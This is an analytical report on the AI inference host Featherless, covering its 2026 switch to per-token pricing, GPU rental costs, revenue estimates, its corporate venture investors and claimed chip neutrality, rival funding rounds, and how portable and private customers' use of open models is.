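Featherless made the change between June and August 2026. In June, its developer page, *Serverless LLM Hosting*, still advertised flat pricing from $10 a month. In late July, Featherless's summary of its site still listed the $10, $25 and $75 plans, though the summary may have been out of date. By August, Featherless was telling anyone with an application to use a new per-token plan, and AI Engineer described the same arrangement that month.

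The $25 plan, now called Chat, has the same four units and 32,000 tokens as before. The $10 plan is gone. Applications need the Developer plan, which starts at $50 a month. Featherless explains that the $50 becomes credit, and each successful request uses some of it, depending on the model and the number of tokens. Unused credit rolls over. Customers who don't want a monthly commitment can buy credit when they need it, and both kinds of account can use up to 100 concurrent units.

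At the price Featherless charged in September, $50 buys 3.3 million output tokens from Kimi K3. A single request running at ten tokens a second, the minimum speed the company promises, would use them up in less than four days.

The change affected $25 subscribers less than businesses. Featherless now forbids Chat subscribers to use the plan for application traffic, background automation, reselling or benchmarking, but its 2024 rules already prohibited most of this. The ban on benchmarking means that anyone who wants to time cold starts across the catalogue has to pay by the token. Businesses can no longer run an application at a fixed price. Cheah had told Latka in April that customers who scaled up to 100 or 1,000 simultaneous requests brought in about half of the company's revenue, so the change affected its most important market. Featherless still promises "flat-rate pricing designed for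 scale with unlimited tokens" on its home page, just above the per-token plan.

Featherless doesn't explain the change on its plans page, but other companies made the same change that summer and gave their reasons. GitHub (2026) moved its programming assistant, Copilot, to usage-based billing on 1 June, saying that this would match prices to actual usage and make the business sustainable. Umans, a small host of open models, ended its unlimited plan around 1 August. Umans said in a notice, reproduced in BMann Consulting's *Umans Cancels Founding Plans* (2026), that many customers now ran groups of agents around the clock on several machines, and that to keep a flat plan it would have had to "slowly fill it with throttles, hidden limits and fair-use enforcement".

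Featherless had already begun to do that. Its $200 Max plan came with a warning that "reduced speeds may apply after continuous usage".

### Why agents break a flat price

A $25 subscriber who keeps one Kimi K3 request running all month, at ten tokens a second, would generate about 26 million tokens. At Featherless's metered prices, those tokens would have cost $263 in August, at $10 per million, and $394 in September, at $15 per million. The subscriber pays less than a tenth of the metered price, even without counting input tokens.

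This doesn't prove that Featherless lost money on such a customer, because retail prices aren't costs. The hardware gives a rough estimate of the cost. Kimi K3 needs eight to twelve MI325X chips, according to Featherless. Eight cost $15,100 a month at the company's lowest rental rate, or as much as 605 subscribers pay. If that server can handle 100 requests at once, Featherless breaks even as long as the average subscriber has a request running for no more than four hours a day. Few people come close to that, because a request runs only while the model is reading or writing, and a person spends most of a conversation reading and typing. An agent, however, can keep a request running for 24 hours.

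A flat price also attracts the customers who cost the most to serve. In June, Featherless was still telling businesses using ten million tokens a day that per-token services would cost them 1.5 to 2 times as much as Scale. A business that used very little would have paid less elsewhere.

The problem is much smaller with small models. Four simultaneous requests to Qwen3.5 9B, each running at ten tokens a second all month, produce 105 million tokens, worth about $16 at the company's August price of $0.15 per million. Featherless could have kept a flat plan for applications that used only small models, but it chose a simpler rule based on whether a person or a program sends the requests.

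### Are its token prices lower than other hosts'?

In August 2026 Featherless compared its prices with Together AI's for 12 models. Ten were cheaper at Featherless, one cost the same and one was more expensive. The table shows seven of these models and the prices Featherless published on 16 September in *The Fireworks AI alternative that doesn't retire your model*, a similar page about Fireworks AI. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, with input first and output second, and the percentages assume equal amounts of input and output.

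| Model | Together, August | Featherless, August | Difference | Featherless, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.39 / 0.97 | 0.14 / 0.40 | −60% | 0.12 / 0.36 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.00 / 15.00 | 2.00 / 10.00 | −33% | 3.00 / 15.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.20 / 4.50 | 0.77 / 3.50 | −25% | 0.80 / 3.40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 1.40 / 4.40 | 1.00 / 4.00 | −14% | 1.40 / 4.40 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.55 | −13% | 0.15 / 0.60 |
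| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.14 / 0.28 | 0.14 / 0.28 | 0% | 0.14 / 0.28 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.30 / 1.20 | 0.55 / 2.20 | +83% | 0.55 / 2.20 |

The price differences vary too much between models for AMD's cheaper chips to fully explain the lower prices. Some of the variation probably comes from how well each model runs on AMD. In Featherless's own throughput figures, AMD's advantage is largest for Gemma 4 31B, the model with the biggest discount. MiniMax M3, the one that costs more, ran badly on AMD's newer MI355X in independent tests.

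The price of GPT-OSS 120B doesn't fit this explanation. If an MI325X did 2.5 times as much of this work as an H100, each token would cost 67 to 74 percent less to produce at the rental prices Featherless quotes. In August, Featherless charged only 13 percent less than Together for the model. Either the hardware saves much less than the company says, or Featherless keeps most of the saving.

In August, Featherless attributed its lower prices to a "structural cost base" and said that the advantage "doesn't expire". By mid-September it had raised the prices of Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B to exactly what Together had charged in August. Its main example in August was a customer who would save $600 a month by running an agent on Kimi K3 at Featherless, but the new price eliminates that saving. Part of the increase for Kimi K3 may reflect a better product, since Featherless expanded the model's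 context from 32,000 tokens in August to 256,000 in September. GLM 5.2's price also rose, though its context stayed at 256,000 tokens.

Featherless seems to set its newer prices by the market. It charges $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM 5.3, the same as Fireworks and the model's developer, Z.ai. In *The Replicate alternative for open-model LLM inference*, Featherless lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at $0.30 and $1.20, which matches DeepSeek's own peak price. But according to a November price guide from Featherless, DeepSeek's peak lasts only seven hours on weekdays, and the price halves for the rest of the week. Featherless says its prices are "mostly level" with those of Fireworks.

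Price comparisons also depend on the ratio of input to output. With equal amounts of each, DeepSeek V4 Pro is 9 percent cheaper at Featherless than at Fireworks. But Featherless charges more for input ($1.60 against $1.32), so a customer whose agent sends ten tokens for every one it receives would pay 12 percent more at Featherless.

### Discounts for repeated input

Agents send most of their input more than once, because each step includes the whole conversation so far. A host that still has the KV cache from the previous step can avoid reprocessing the repeated input, and many hosts charge much less for these "cached" tokens. Featherless has given conflicting accounts of whether it offers this discount, and the newer ones are more reliable. In August it said it did not offer one yet. In September, both its documentation and its page about Fireworks described a discount that applies automatically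 when a request begins with about 1,000 or more tokens that the system has recently processed. Cached input costs $0.30 per million tokens instead of $3.00 for Kimi K3, and $0.26 instead of $1.40 for GLM 5.3.

For agents, this can matter more than the headline price. An agent using Kimi K3 might send 100 million tokens a month, 80 million of them cached, and receive 10 million. In August this would have cost $300 at Featherless and $234 at Together, even though Featherless's advertised price was one third lower. In September, after Featherless raised its advertised price, the same usage would have cost $234 there too, 22 percent less than in August.

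### What $7,500 a month buys

The $7,500 node, which Featherless manages, is for customers with steady, heavy traffic. Two of the company's own pages confirm that the "full" node it compares with Together's has only four GPUs. *Take back control of your coding-AI bill* specifies four MI325Xs for each instance, and the November price guide calls the same unit a "half node".

At $7,500 a month for four MI325Xs, the price works out at $2.57 an hour for each GPU. Eight would cost $15,100 to $19,200 a month at Featherless's hourly rental rates, so it could hardly sell eight with engineering support for $7,500. The price is a discount even for four, which cost about $9,600 to rent by the hour for a full month, without engineering support. In return, the customer gives up flexibility, because Featherless bills dedicated GPUs monthly but aims for a twelve-month term.

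In its price guide, Featherless says a node becomes cheaper above about 45 million tokens a day. This compares GLM 5.3 on a node with Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's closed model, which costs $5.60 per million tokens if 90 percent are input and none are cached. A customer willing to use GLM 5.3 can also buy it from Featherless by the token, at $1.70 per million for the same mix. The guide's table leaves out that option, which is shown in the middle column here.

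| Tokens a day | Opus 5.5, per token | GLM 5.3, per token | GLM 5.3 on a node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $840 | $255 | $7,500 |
| 50 million | $8,400 | $2,550 | $7,500 |
| 200 million | $33,600 | $10,200 | $7,500 |

Featherless recommends the node at 50 million tokens a day, although its metered service would cost a third as much. The node becomes cheaper than metered GLM 5.3 at about 147 million tokens a day, or at an even higher volume for a customer with a lot of cached input.

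For very heavy use, the node is much cheaper than paying by the token. Featherless describes a team whose eight coding agents run continuously and in a month produce 1 billion tokens of output from 15 billion tokens of new input and 100 billion of cached input. This would cost $40,400 at the company's September per-token prices for GLM 5.2. The company says four MI325Xs, which would cost the team $7,592, can handle about that much work.

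This is the best available evidence that token prices cover the cost of popular models. If Featherless can afford to rent out four GPUs for $7,500, the same GPUs in its shared pool need to earn only about 19 percent of what they could at full load. The rest of the price covers idle hours and, presumably, profit. The estimate could be wrong because the capacity figure comes from the company's own benchmark, or because Featherless might be renting out nodes at a loss to win customers. The second is less likely, since SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning an MI325X at $1.10 an hour, so both the owner and Featherless could make money at Featherless's rate of $2.57.

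An earlier flat-rate offer for heavy users charged more per token. In *Are you using more than 10B tokens / month?*, Featherless offered "bulk instances" for background work at $5,000 a month each, with a refund if the customer saved nothing in the first month. Four instances could process over 40 billion tokens a month, at a price of about $0.50 per million. The price for the eight coding agents would be less than $0.07 per million, though mainly because so much of their input is cached.

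### Who pays for the unpopular models?

Token prices work much less well for rarely used fine-tunes. Featherless says it charges the base model's rate for a public fine-tune. At that rate, a fine-tune of Qwen3.5 9B cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.15 per million output tokens in August. A support chat with 3,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, one of the examples in the company's price guide, would bring in $0.00036 on this model.

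Suppose only one customer is using the fine-tune, and the model generates 150 tokens a second. The answer takes about 2.7 seconds. At $2.59 an hour, an MI325X costs $0.0019 for that time, and the customer's payment covers a fifth of that cost. If the model wasn't loaded, a five-second cold start adds $0.0036, ten times what the customer pays. The GPU also brings in no revenue between the customer's messages unless the system swaps in another model.

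Six customers sending requests to the same fine-tune without a break would roughly cover the cost of the GPU. Popular models easily get that much use, but most of the catalogue doesn't. Featherless can lower the cost by using cheaper chips or keeping several small models on one GPU, and it surely rents GPUs for less than it charges. The higher rates on some rarely used models also help, but by this calculation they would have to be at least five times the normal price to cover the cost of a customer using a GPU alone.

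The $25 Chat plan has a milder version of the same problem. At $2.59 an hour, $25 covers 9.7 hours of MI325X rental a month, or 19 minutes a day. A subscriber who uses an obscure fine-tune for an hour every evening would cost Featherless more than $25 a month if the GPU stayed reserved between messages. The cost of serving a popular model is shared among everyone using it.

Featherless may be right to host unpopular models even at a loss. Cheah told Latka that people come for the unusual fine-tunes, try the $25 plan and sometimes become large customers. One model from the Chinese company StepFun, which hardly any other provider offered, had brought in several contracts. In that case the unpopular models work as advertising, and revenue from the busy models and dedicated nodes has to cover the cost of hosting them.

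### Renting chips while rents double

Featherless rents most of its GPUs. Its founder explained why in *$2 H100s*, an article for the newsletter Latent Space, arguing that the price of renting an H100 had collapsed (Cheah, 2024). In 2023, when AI start-ups were competing for the chips, the rent rose from about $4.70 an hour to more than $8. By early 2024 it had fallen to about $2.85, and that August people who needed a few GPUs for days or weeks could find them for $1 to $2.

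Cheah gave several causes. Start-ups that had reserved GPUs for years were reselling the time they no longer needed. Good open models had appeared, so companies fine-tuned those instead of training their own, which takes far fewer GPUs. The largest AI companies were building their own data centres, and delayed shipments from 2023 were finally arriving. Cheah estimated that an H100 cost about $50,000 to install and maintain. Over five years, it would earn more than the stock market only if its rent started above $2.85, and it would lose money below $1.65.

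The conclusion was to rent H100s rather than buy them. Featherless said it avoided new hardware "like the plague" and rented from several suppliers, preferably using Amazon's "spot" capacity, which is cheap because Amazon can take it back at short notice. As a renter, the company would benefit from each further fall in prices, while owners would hold chips that had lost their value. Cheah also wrote that Featherless was already "hardware profitable", presumably meaning that revenue covered the cost of GPUs but not necessarily salaries.

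Prices did fall further, until early 2025, but later rose. Latent Space's *H100 prices are melting UP* (2026), a follow-up in the same newsletter, reported in March that rents had risen sharply since December 2025, the month the Series A closed. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, SemiAnalysis put the increase at 40 percent and attributed it to demand for Anthropic's models, new funding for AI labs, and the growing use of open models such as GLM and Kimi. By 25 November 2026, the median rent across 45 providers was $4.00 an hour, up 17 percent in 90 days, according to Morph's *NVIDIA H100 Price and Specs (November 2026)* (2026). The cheapest H100 in stock still cost $1.99 an hour, so a customer who shops around can pay about half the median.

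The rise has made the decision to rent look worse. An H100 now rents for $4.00, well above the $2.85 that Cheah considered the minimum for a good investment. But Featherless's whole $5 million seed round would have bought only 100 H100s at $50,000 each, and the company would now own chips that are slower and have less memory than the ones it rents.

Rising GPU rents also help explain the changes of 2026. Growth in open models brings Featherless customers, but it also raises those rents. A $25 monthly subscription brings in the same amount whether a GPU costs $2 or $4 an hour, so when rents double, each subscriber can use only half as much before the company loses money. Token prices are easier to adjust, and Featherless raised several in September. Fireworks had raised its hourly GPU prices on September 1, from $7 to $8 for an H100 and from $10 to $13 for a B200.

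Dedicated nodes carry a different risk, because a customer who signs for twelve months at $7,500 expects that price to hold. If Featherless rents the GPUs month by month, a rise in rents reduces its margin. It can avoid this by also renting for twelve months, but then it has to pay for the GPUs even if the customer leaves or market prices fall, as they did in 2024.

### Revenue in April 2026

The only public revenue figure for Featherless, which other sites repeat, is a range of $250,000 to $500,000 a month. It comes from Latka's interview with Cheah in April 2026, and both ends are Latka's guesses. Cheah said Featherless had more than 10,000 customers and that the typical entry-level customer paid $25 a month. Latka multiplied the two and asked whether revenue was about $250,000 a month, and Cheah said it was higher. Latka then suggested $500,000, and Cheah said the company was "not yet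 at that number" but could reach it within a few months.

Revenue per customer works out at $25 to $50 a month. If large customers brought in half of the total, the others paid an average of $12.50 to $25, which is consistent with a mix of $10 and $25 plans.

Latka's summary also says that the largest customer pays $1 million to $2 million a year. That would be $83,000 to $167,000 a month, or 17 to 67 percent of all revenue. This may be a misunderstanding. In the conversation, Cheah said that renting two of the biggest servers at full capacity would be worth $1 million a year and that the company was negotiating contracts worth several million, but neither remark was about an existing customer. AI Engineer's August profile still gave the April revenue figures, so it doesn't show whether any of those contracts were signed.

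Cheah didn't discuss profit, but the interview allows an estimate. Featherless had 27 employees, so payroll was about $340,000 a month if each cost $150,000 a year. Cheah also agreed when Latka suggested that the company spent more than $100,000 a month on servers. At $2.59 an hour per GPU, $100,000 a month rents only 53 GPUs, while a fleet of 300 would cost $567,000. Total costs would then have been between $440,000 and $900,000 a month, against revenue of $250,000 to $500,000. Featherless would have broken even only if its revenue was near the top of that range and its costs were near the bottom of theirs. With the lowest revenue and highest costs, it would have lost about $650,000 a month.

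At that rate, the Series A would last two and a half years. If Featherless instead spent the whole $20 million renting chips, it could get about 880 MI325Xs for a year at $2.59 an hour each. With the same money, it could have rented 1,140 H100s for a year at the 2024 price of $2 an hour, but only 570 at the median price in November 2026. Keeping 880 GPUs after the first year would cost $1.7 million a month, more than three times the most the company could have earned in April.

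## Why did the venture funds of AMD, Airbus and BMW invest, and is the company neutral?

A corporate venture fund can gain from a start-up if the start-up's shares rise in value or if it helps the parent company's business. How much the benefit to the parent matters depends largely on whose money the fund invests and who approves its deals, and the funds of AMD, Airbus and BMW differ in both respects.

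### The funds and their stated reasons

AMD Ventures, AMD's corporate venture arm, offers start-ups money, access to AMD's Instinct GPUs, help from its engineers, introductions to its customers and joint selling. AMD also promises publicity, including speaking slots at its events. Featherless shared an AMD session with TensorWave in July 2026. According to AMD Ventures' *Advancing AI by Investing in the Innovators Shaping the Future*, the fund has more than 70 active companies in its portfolio and has invested over $2 billion in AI.

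One of those companies is TensorWave, the cloud that runs only on AMD chips. Venture Capital Archive, an investor directory, also lists Hugging Face, Fireworks AI and the cloud company Vultr. The directory is partly out of date, since it names someone else as head of the fund. If the list is right, AMD has backed both Featherless's most important partner and one of its largest competitors.

Sagi Paz, who heads AMD Ventures, said that Featherless "supports a more competitive and diverse ecosystem", according to Tech.eu's *Featherless.ai secures $20M to expand serverless platform for open-source AI*. The statement didn't mention AMD's chips. Paz was more direct about the fund's interests in July, in an interview at an AMD event for SiliconANGLE's *Physical AI emerges as AMD Ventures’ next major focus* (2026), which was sponsored coverage. Paz said that each investment has to make sense on its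 own, but that the fund gets excited when AMD can add something other investors can't. The fund puts between $1 million and tens of millions of dollars into each investment.

Airbus Ventures is more independent of its parent. Airbus still chose the fund's leaders in 2016 (Airbus, 2016). Lewis Pinault, a partner at the fund, has since described an "air gap" between the two, according to OODA Loop, a technology and security news site. Airbus is one of several investors in the fund, and an independent committee decides on deals. *Airbus Ventures*, a page in a directory of technology investors, lists the latest fund at $155 million, most of it from outside Airbus.

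Featherless, which hosts language models, is an unusual investment for Airbus Ventures, whose best-known holdings are in space, including the lunar transport company ispace and the satellite-tracking company LeoLabs. NVCA's *Member Spotlight*, a profile by the American venture capital association, does list "next-generation computing" among the fund's fields. Its recent deal most similar to Featherless is Bifrost AI, which generates 3D scenes for training robots.

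Airbus Ventures gave different reasons for investing in the two rounds. At the seed round, Yuichiro Hikosaka, a principal in Tokyo, argued for the founders' research in the fund's statement, saying that the inefficiency of transformers threatened to stifle competition. For the Series A, the fund's spokesperson, Hitchcock, focused on the catalogue instead. In *Featherless.ai raises USD $20 million to expand open AI* (Salivio, 2026), Hitchcock says that loading models in seconds while keeping GPUs busy "finally makes the long tail commercially feasible". The long tail here means the millions of specialised models that few people use.

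Most models can plausibly load in seconds, but the claim of commercial feasibility is harder to accept, because token prices don't seem to cover the cost of serving a fine-tune with only one user. Hitchcock may have seen better internal figures, or may have been thinking of customers who rent whole GPUs.

BMW Group's *BMW i Ventures announces 300 million fund to back AI startups* calls BMW i Ventures the "independent venture capital fund of the BMW Group". But it is less financially independent than Airbus Ventures. BMW supplies all of the new fund's $300 million, according to S&P Global's *BMW i Ventures launches $300 million fund to support AI startups*. The fund's themes include AI agents, robotics, industrial software and supply chains.

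BMWBlog reported in late April 2026 that BMW i Ventures hadn't yet invested anything from its new fund but had backed five unnamed AI start-ups from the previous one. The Featherless round closed in December 2025, so BMW i Ventures' money must have come from an earlier fund, and Featherless may well be one of the five. Kasper Sage, the firm's managing partner, told Tech.eu that companies want more control over "performance, cost, and where their data lives", and that future business uses of AI will need many different models.

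None of these statements named the parent as a customer, so any benefit to Airbus or BMW has to be inferred. Both are European manufacturers with confidential designs and many specialised tasks, which makes them the kind of customer Featherless wants. A small investment would give BMW's engineers an early look at the technology. Airbus Ventures probably invested mainly for profit, because most of its investors gain nothing if Airbus gets better software. AMD has the clearest business interest of the three, because it makes the chips that Featherless rents.

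### What AMD gains when a model runs on ROCm

Nvidia's lead rests partly on buyers' confidence that any model will work on its chips. If a company uses ten models and each has an independent 95 percent chance of running well on AMD hardware, the chance that all ten do is only 60 percent. With a 99 percent chance for each model, it is 90 percent. A company that needs Nvidia chips for even one model may use them for everything, since supporting two kinds takes more engineering time. Each model that runs well on ROCm therefore removes a reason to buy Nvidia.

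A host like Featherless also helps AMD reach developers who would never move their own code to ROCm. These developers send text to an API and get text back, without needing to know which chip produced it. The convenience of CUDA matters little to them because they don't program the GPU themselves.

The catalogue is worth less to AMD than its size suggests, though, because most of the models share one of about 225 structures. Featherless's fixes also help other AMD customers only if they are added to public software such as vLLM. AMD's biggest customers don't need a large catalogue, because they mostly run a few models of their own. *Spotlight on Levered Chip Financing Heightens* (Sirois, 2026) lists OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the buyers of AMD's next chips, with Anthropic alone planning to deploy up to two gigawatts of them.

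This strategy is an inference from AMD's position in the market. Paz hasn't given it as the reason for this deal, although AMD, as Nvidia's main rival, would obviously want "a more competitive ecosystem".

### When chipmakers fund their customers

A wider problem with investments like AMD's is that a chipmaker can end up funding its own sales. If a chipmaker invests $100 million in a start-up, and the start-up spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $100 million in sales. At a gross margin of 72 percent, the top of the range Nvidia expected for the end of 2026, those products cost $28 million to make. The chipmaker has therefore spent a net $28 million and holds shares that it bought for $100 million.

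If the start-up finds enough paying customers, both it and the chipmaker benefit. If it doesn't, the chipmaker's shares in it lose their value and its orders stop at the same time. Other investors, who took the earlier sales as a sign of demand, then learn that the chipmaker paid for those sales itself.

Nvidia has done this on the largest scale. Smith (2025), in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, quotes a Bloomberg report that Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which in turn committed to filling data centres with millions of Nvidia chips. According to Sirois, by October 2026 Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs and agreed to guarantee up to $108.5 billion of its partners' obligations, more than its quarterly revenue. Some of this support assures lenders that the data centres they finance will earn a minimum income even if too few customers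 use them.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered the criticism: "We know some will call this circular financing. We see it differently." Nvidia argues that its risk is limited because computing power is interchangeable, so if one customer fails, another can use the chips. That is reasonable if a single customer gets into trouble, but not if demand falls everywhere at once. Sirois is sceptical too, and points to the fall in the shares of CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, as a sign of how quickly lenders can lose confidence.

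Sirois contrasts this with AMD, which signs large contracts "with no disclosed financing support". That is too generous to AMD, which in October 2025 gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. OpenAI receives the warrants in stages as it deploys AMD chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets, so they work like a discount paid in AMD shares. A month later, AMD (2025) announced plans for a joint venture with Cisco and HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to build up to a gigawatt of data centres by 2030. AMD is a founding investor in the venture and one of its two exclusive technology partners.

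Chipmakers have also invested in companies that do the same work as Featherless. In January 2026 Nvidia reportedly put $150 million into Baseten, half of that company's round, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI inference startup Baseten hits $5B valuation in $300M round* (2026).

The Featherless round is far too small to affect AMD's accounts. AMD had revenue of $11.5 billion in the quarter that Sirois describes, or more than $20 million every four hours. Even if Featherless spent the whole round on AMD hardware, it would add up to only 0.3 percent of one quarter's data-centre sales. Most of the money would instead go to the companies that own the chips. AMD has invested in some of those companies as well as in Featherless. One is TensorWave, which bought AMD chips and whose servers Featherless uses.

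The sum is large for Featherless, however. Its revenue in April 2026 was between $3 million and $6 million a year. If AMD Ventures contributed a third of the round, its investment exceeded a year of Featherless's revenue. The concern with an investment this large is whether it influences which chips Featherless uses and recommends.

### How neutral is Featherless?

In its announcement, Featherless called itself "unaligned with any hyperscaler, any chipmaker, any proprietary ecosystem". (A hyperscaler is one of the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon or Google.) Featherless also described a "strategic partnership with AMD" and promised "full AMD/ROCm support", without naming any other chipmaker. Since then it has opened its AMD-based rental service and promoted AMD's chips with a speed claim that independent tests don't support.

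Some evidence does point toward neutrality. Featherless also offers Nvidia chips to business customers and recommends them to anyone who depends heavily on CUDA. Its own GLM 5.2 test showed four Nvidia B300s slightly ahead of four AMD MI325Xs.

The mix of investors also limits AMD's influence. The other five funds have no obvious reason to want Featherless to pay more for AMD chips than for Nvidia ones. Salivio quotes Matta of Panache on the risk that "a few players from one country" will dominate AI, and Yao of Kickstart on the company's technical edge in inference, but neither mentioned a chipmaker.

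AMD's investment did not create Featherless's preference for AMD either. AMD and TensorWave had already sponsored computing time for the RADLADS research in 2025, and AMD's memory is cheap enough to attract a company that needs to keep many models ready. Featherless might have made the same choice without AMD's money, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it is following its own interests or its investor's.

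"Neutral" fairly describes what customers can rent from Featherless, but "unaligned" is wrong for its commercial ties, because a chipmaker co-led its largest funding round and is its strategic partner. Few of its large competitors could call themselves unaligned either. Nvidia has invested in Baseten, Together AI and Fal, and CapitalG, a fund that belongs to Google's parent company, co-led Baseten's January round. Featherless's claim to be independent of hyperscalers has more support, because no hyperscaler's fund took part in either of its announced rounds.

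The tie to AMD would matter most if Featherless had agreed to rent or buy a minimum number of AMD chips, or if it would lose discounts by using more Nvidia chips. Either term would give it a reason to run a model on AMD hardware even when Nvidia's was cheaper. The announcement mentions no such terms, but companies rarely publish them.

AMD's rights on the board also matter. Paz told SiliconANGLE that the fund has an observer instead of a board seat at about half of its companies, to avoid conflicts of duty. A director has to act in the start-up's interest even when this hurts AMD. An observer doesn't vote, but usually hears the discussion and gets the same papers, which at Featherless could include the prices Nvidia's suppliers offer. If AMD also holds shares in Fireworks, Featherless has a second reason to be careful about what an observer learns.

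AMD might also have the right to match any offer for Featherless.ai, which would discourage other bidders. This is plausible because SiliconANGLE describes acquisitions as part of AMD's AI strategy, alongside research and investments.

Featherless could provide some evidence of whether it is neutral, without revealing any contracts, by publishing which chip serves each model and what a million tokens would cost on the alternatives. The share of its tokens that come from AMD chips wouldn't be enough, because a high share might only mean that those chips are cheaper. If Featherless moved models to Nvidia whenever Nvidia was cheaper, AMD's stake would matter little to customers.

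### How the round compares with its rivals'

Twenty million dollars is a small round for this industry. Baseten announced a round 150 times as large on 3 December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *Baseten Raises $3 Billion at $30 Billion Valuation*). Webrazzi's *Baseten, 30 milyar dolar değerleme üzerinden 3 milyar dolar yatırım aldı* (2026) confirms that the money came in two stages, at valuations of $26 billion and $30 billion. Stanciuc's *AI inference startup Fal doubles its value to $16B* (2026) covers Fal, which runs image, video and audio models, and gives the latest rounds of Fireworks and Modal. The figures for Together AI and Marlowe come from Stanciuc's *Together AI raises 800 million dollars in Series C* and *Marlowe raises a $277M seed*, and those for Infinity come from Dina.

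| Company | Announced in 2026 | Raised | Valuation | Compared with Featherless's round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseten | December | $3 billion | $26–30 billion | 150 times |
| Fireworks | July | $1.5 billion | $17.5 billion | 75 times |
| Fal | November | $1.3 billion | $16 billion | 65 times |
| Together AI | July | $800 million | over $8 billion | 40 times |
| Modal | October | $750 million | $15.75 billion | 38 times |
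| Marlowe | November | $277 million | $1.15 billion | 14 times |
| Featherless | April | $20 million | undisclosed | – |
| Infinity | July | $15 million | $100 million | 0.75 times |

Marlowe, which builds data centres for inference, and Infinity, which sells porting software, aren't direct competitors.

Featherless raised a lot relative to its revenue. The round equaled three to seven years of sales at April's rate. Fal's round equaled about a year and a half of sales at the $800 million annual rate it had reached earlier in 2026. Fal's investors valued it at 20 times that revenue. At the same multiple, Featherless would be worth $60 million to $120 million, and the $20 million would have bought 17 to 33 percent of the company. This is only a rough guide, because investors pay more for companies they expect to grow faster.

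The larger companies are spending mainly on computing power. Burkay Gur, Fal's chief executive, said the company couldn't serve all its customers in the summer and had to limit their use. Fal will buy more capacity and add to its staff of 185. Baseten used earlier funding to acquire Parsed, which works on reinforcement learning, and Blaxel, which builds infrastructure for agents. Faisal said Baseten also plans to buy its own data-centre capacity.

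Owning capacity protects a company from rising rents, which have hurt hosts since December 2025. At the $50,000 per H100 that Cheah estimated in 2024, Baseten's $3 billion would buy 60,000 chips, while Featherless's $20 million would buy 400. Larger companies can also process requests in larger batches, which lowers the cost of each token. Gur expects the largest companies to win.

Featherless avoids part of this competition by hosting models that the others don't. A company with Fal's revenue gains almost nothing from hosting a fine-tune with three users, but Featherless can win a customer by doing so. However, Featherless also needs customers who rent whole nodes to run popular models such as GLM 5.2, and it competes for them with much richer companies.

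Featherless's experience with AMD chips is a less secure advantage. Marlowe plans to open a data centre with AMD's newest systems in the second quarter of 2027, and has raised 14 times as much money as Featherless. Infinity could sell the software work needed to use AMD chips to any host. AMD gains from all of these companies, so it has little reason to favour Featherless over the others.

The investors can still do well if Featherless stays small. If the round valued it at $100 million, they would make five times their money on a sale at $500 million, provided later rounds didn't dilute their shares. Investors who bought into Baseten at $30 billion would need it to reach $150 billion for the same return. Larger hosts are also willing to buy small companies for their technology, as Baseten has done twice.

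## What does a customer gain and risk by running open models this way?

Very few Featherless customers own what they build on, although Cheah told Tech.eu that the company lets them build "on a foundation they actually own rather than one they merely rent". Customers rent the GPUs, most of which Featherless itself rents from data centres. They use the model under a licence from its developer, and Featherless states in its terms that it grants no rights in any model.

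If a company that sells a closed model retires it, raises the price or closes a customer's account, the customer may have to rebuild around a different model. With an open-weight model, the customer can take the same weights to another host or run them in-house, and nobody can remotely delete a downloaded copy. It makes sense to download the weights early, because uploaders can remove models from Hugging Face, and Featherless reserves the right to drop a whole architecture along with its fine-tunes.

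How easily a customer can leave a host depends on the model. Of the 29 hosts that Li, He and colleagues tracked in late 2025 for *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), 23 offered DeepSeek V3 or R1. An obscure fine-tune may have no other host, but if it has 8 billion parameters, it fits on a good home graphics card. Leaving is hardest with a very large model that few hosts offer, since running a model like GLM 5.2 in-house takes four MI325X GPUs.

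Customers with their own servers come closest to what Cheah described, since he told Latka that Featherless can also run its service on their hardware.

### What the common API makes portable

Featherless uses the request format that OpenAI introduced and most other hosts have copied. According to Featherless, most applications can switch to it by changing a web address and an API key.

The format doesn't guarantee that an application will work the same way on every host. Li and colleagues found hosts that nominally supported it but returned wrong error codes, sent empty error messages or ignored some settings. Hosts also differ in how much text they accept. Featherless allows up to 256,000 tokens on its shared servers and a million on dedicated ones, so an application built for the dedicated service may not work anywhere else.

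The shared format can also make a model perform worse. *Why benchmarking is hard*, a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites a report from the developer MiniMax. The score on a test of customer-service agents differed by 23 percentage points between MiniMax's own API and the shared format.

Private fine-tunes are easy to move, because Featherless loads them from the customer's own Hugging Face account. Agents take more work to move, because their saved files are in Featherless's storage and the API has no standard way to transfer them. Customers with dedicated GPUs also lose the tuning done by Featherless's engineers, who choose the number format and batching and improve both over time.

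That tuning can decide whether a model works at all. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM. Moonshot AI, the model's developer, had made 1,286 successful tool calls in the same test without a formatting error. (A tool call is a structured request from the model to another program, such as a search engine.) The engineer called the first attempt with the public weights "broken".

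Customers may save money by switching between hosts from one request to the next. Li and colleagues calculated that sending each request to the best available host would cut the cost of Qwen3-32B by 37.8 percent compared with the developer's own API, and raise the average speed of DeepSeek V3.2 by about 90 percent. But they work for a company that sells this kind of routing, and they didn't check whether the answers were equally good.

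### What Featherless keeps

Featherless' *Privacy Policy* (2024) says the company doesn't collect or store prompts or completions. It keeps an email address, payment details, and counts of prompts and tokens. It may also keep sampler settings, such as how randomly the model picks its next token. Featherless' *Privacy and Logging* (2026) repeats the promise for everything customers send through the API. Neither document mentions an outside audit, and Featherless can change the policy without notice.

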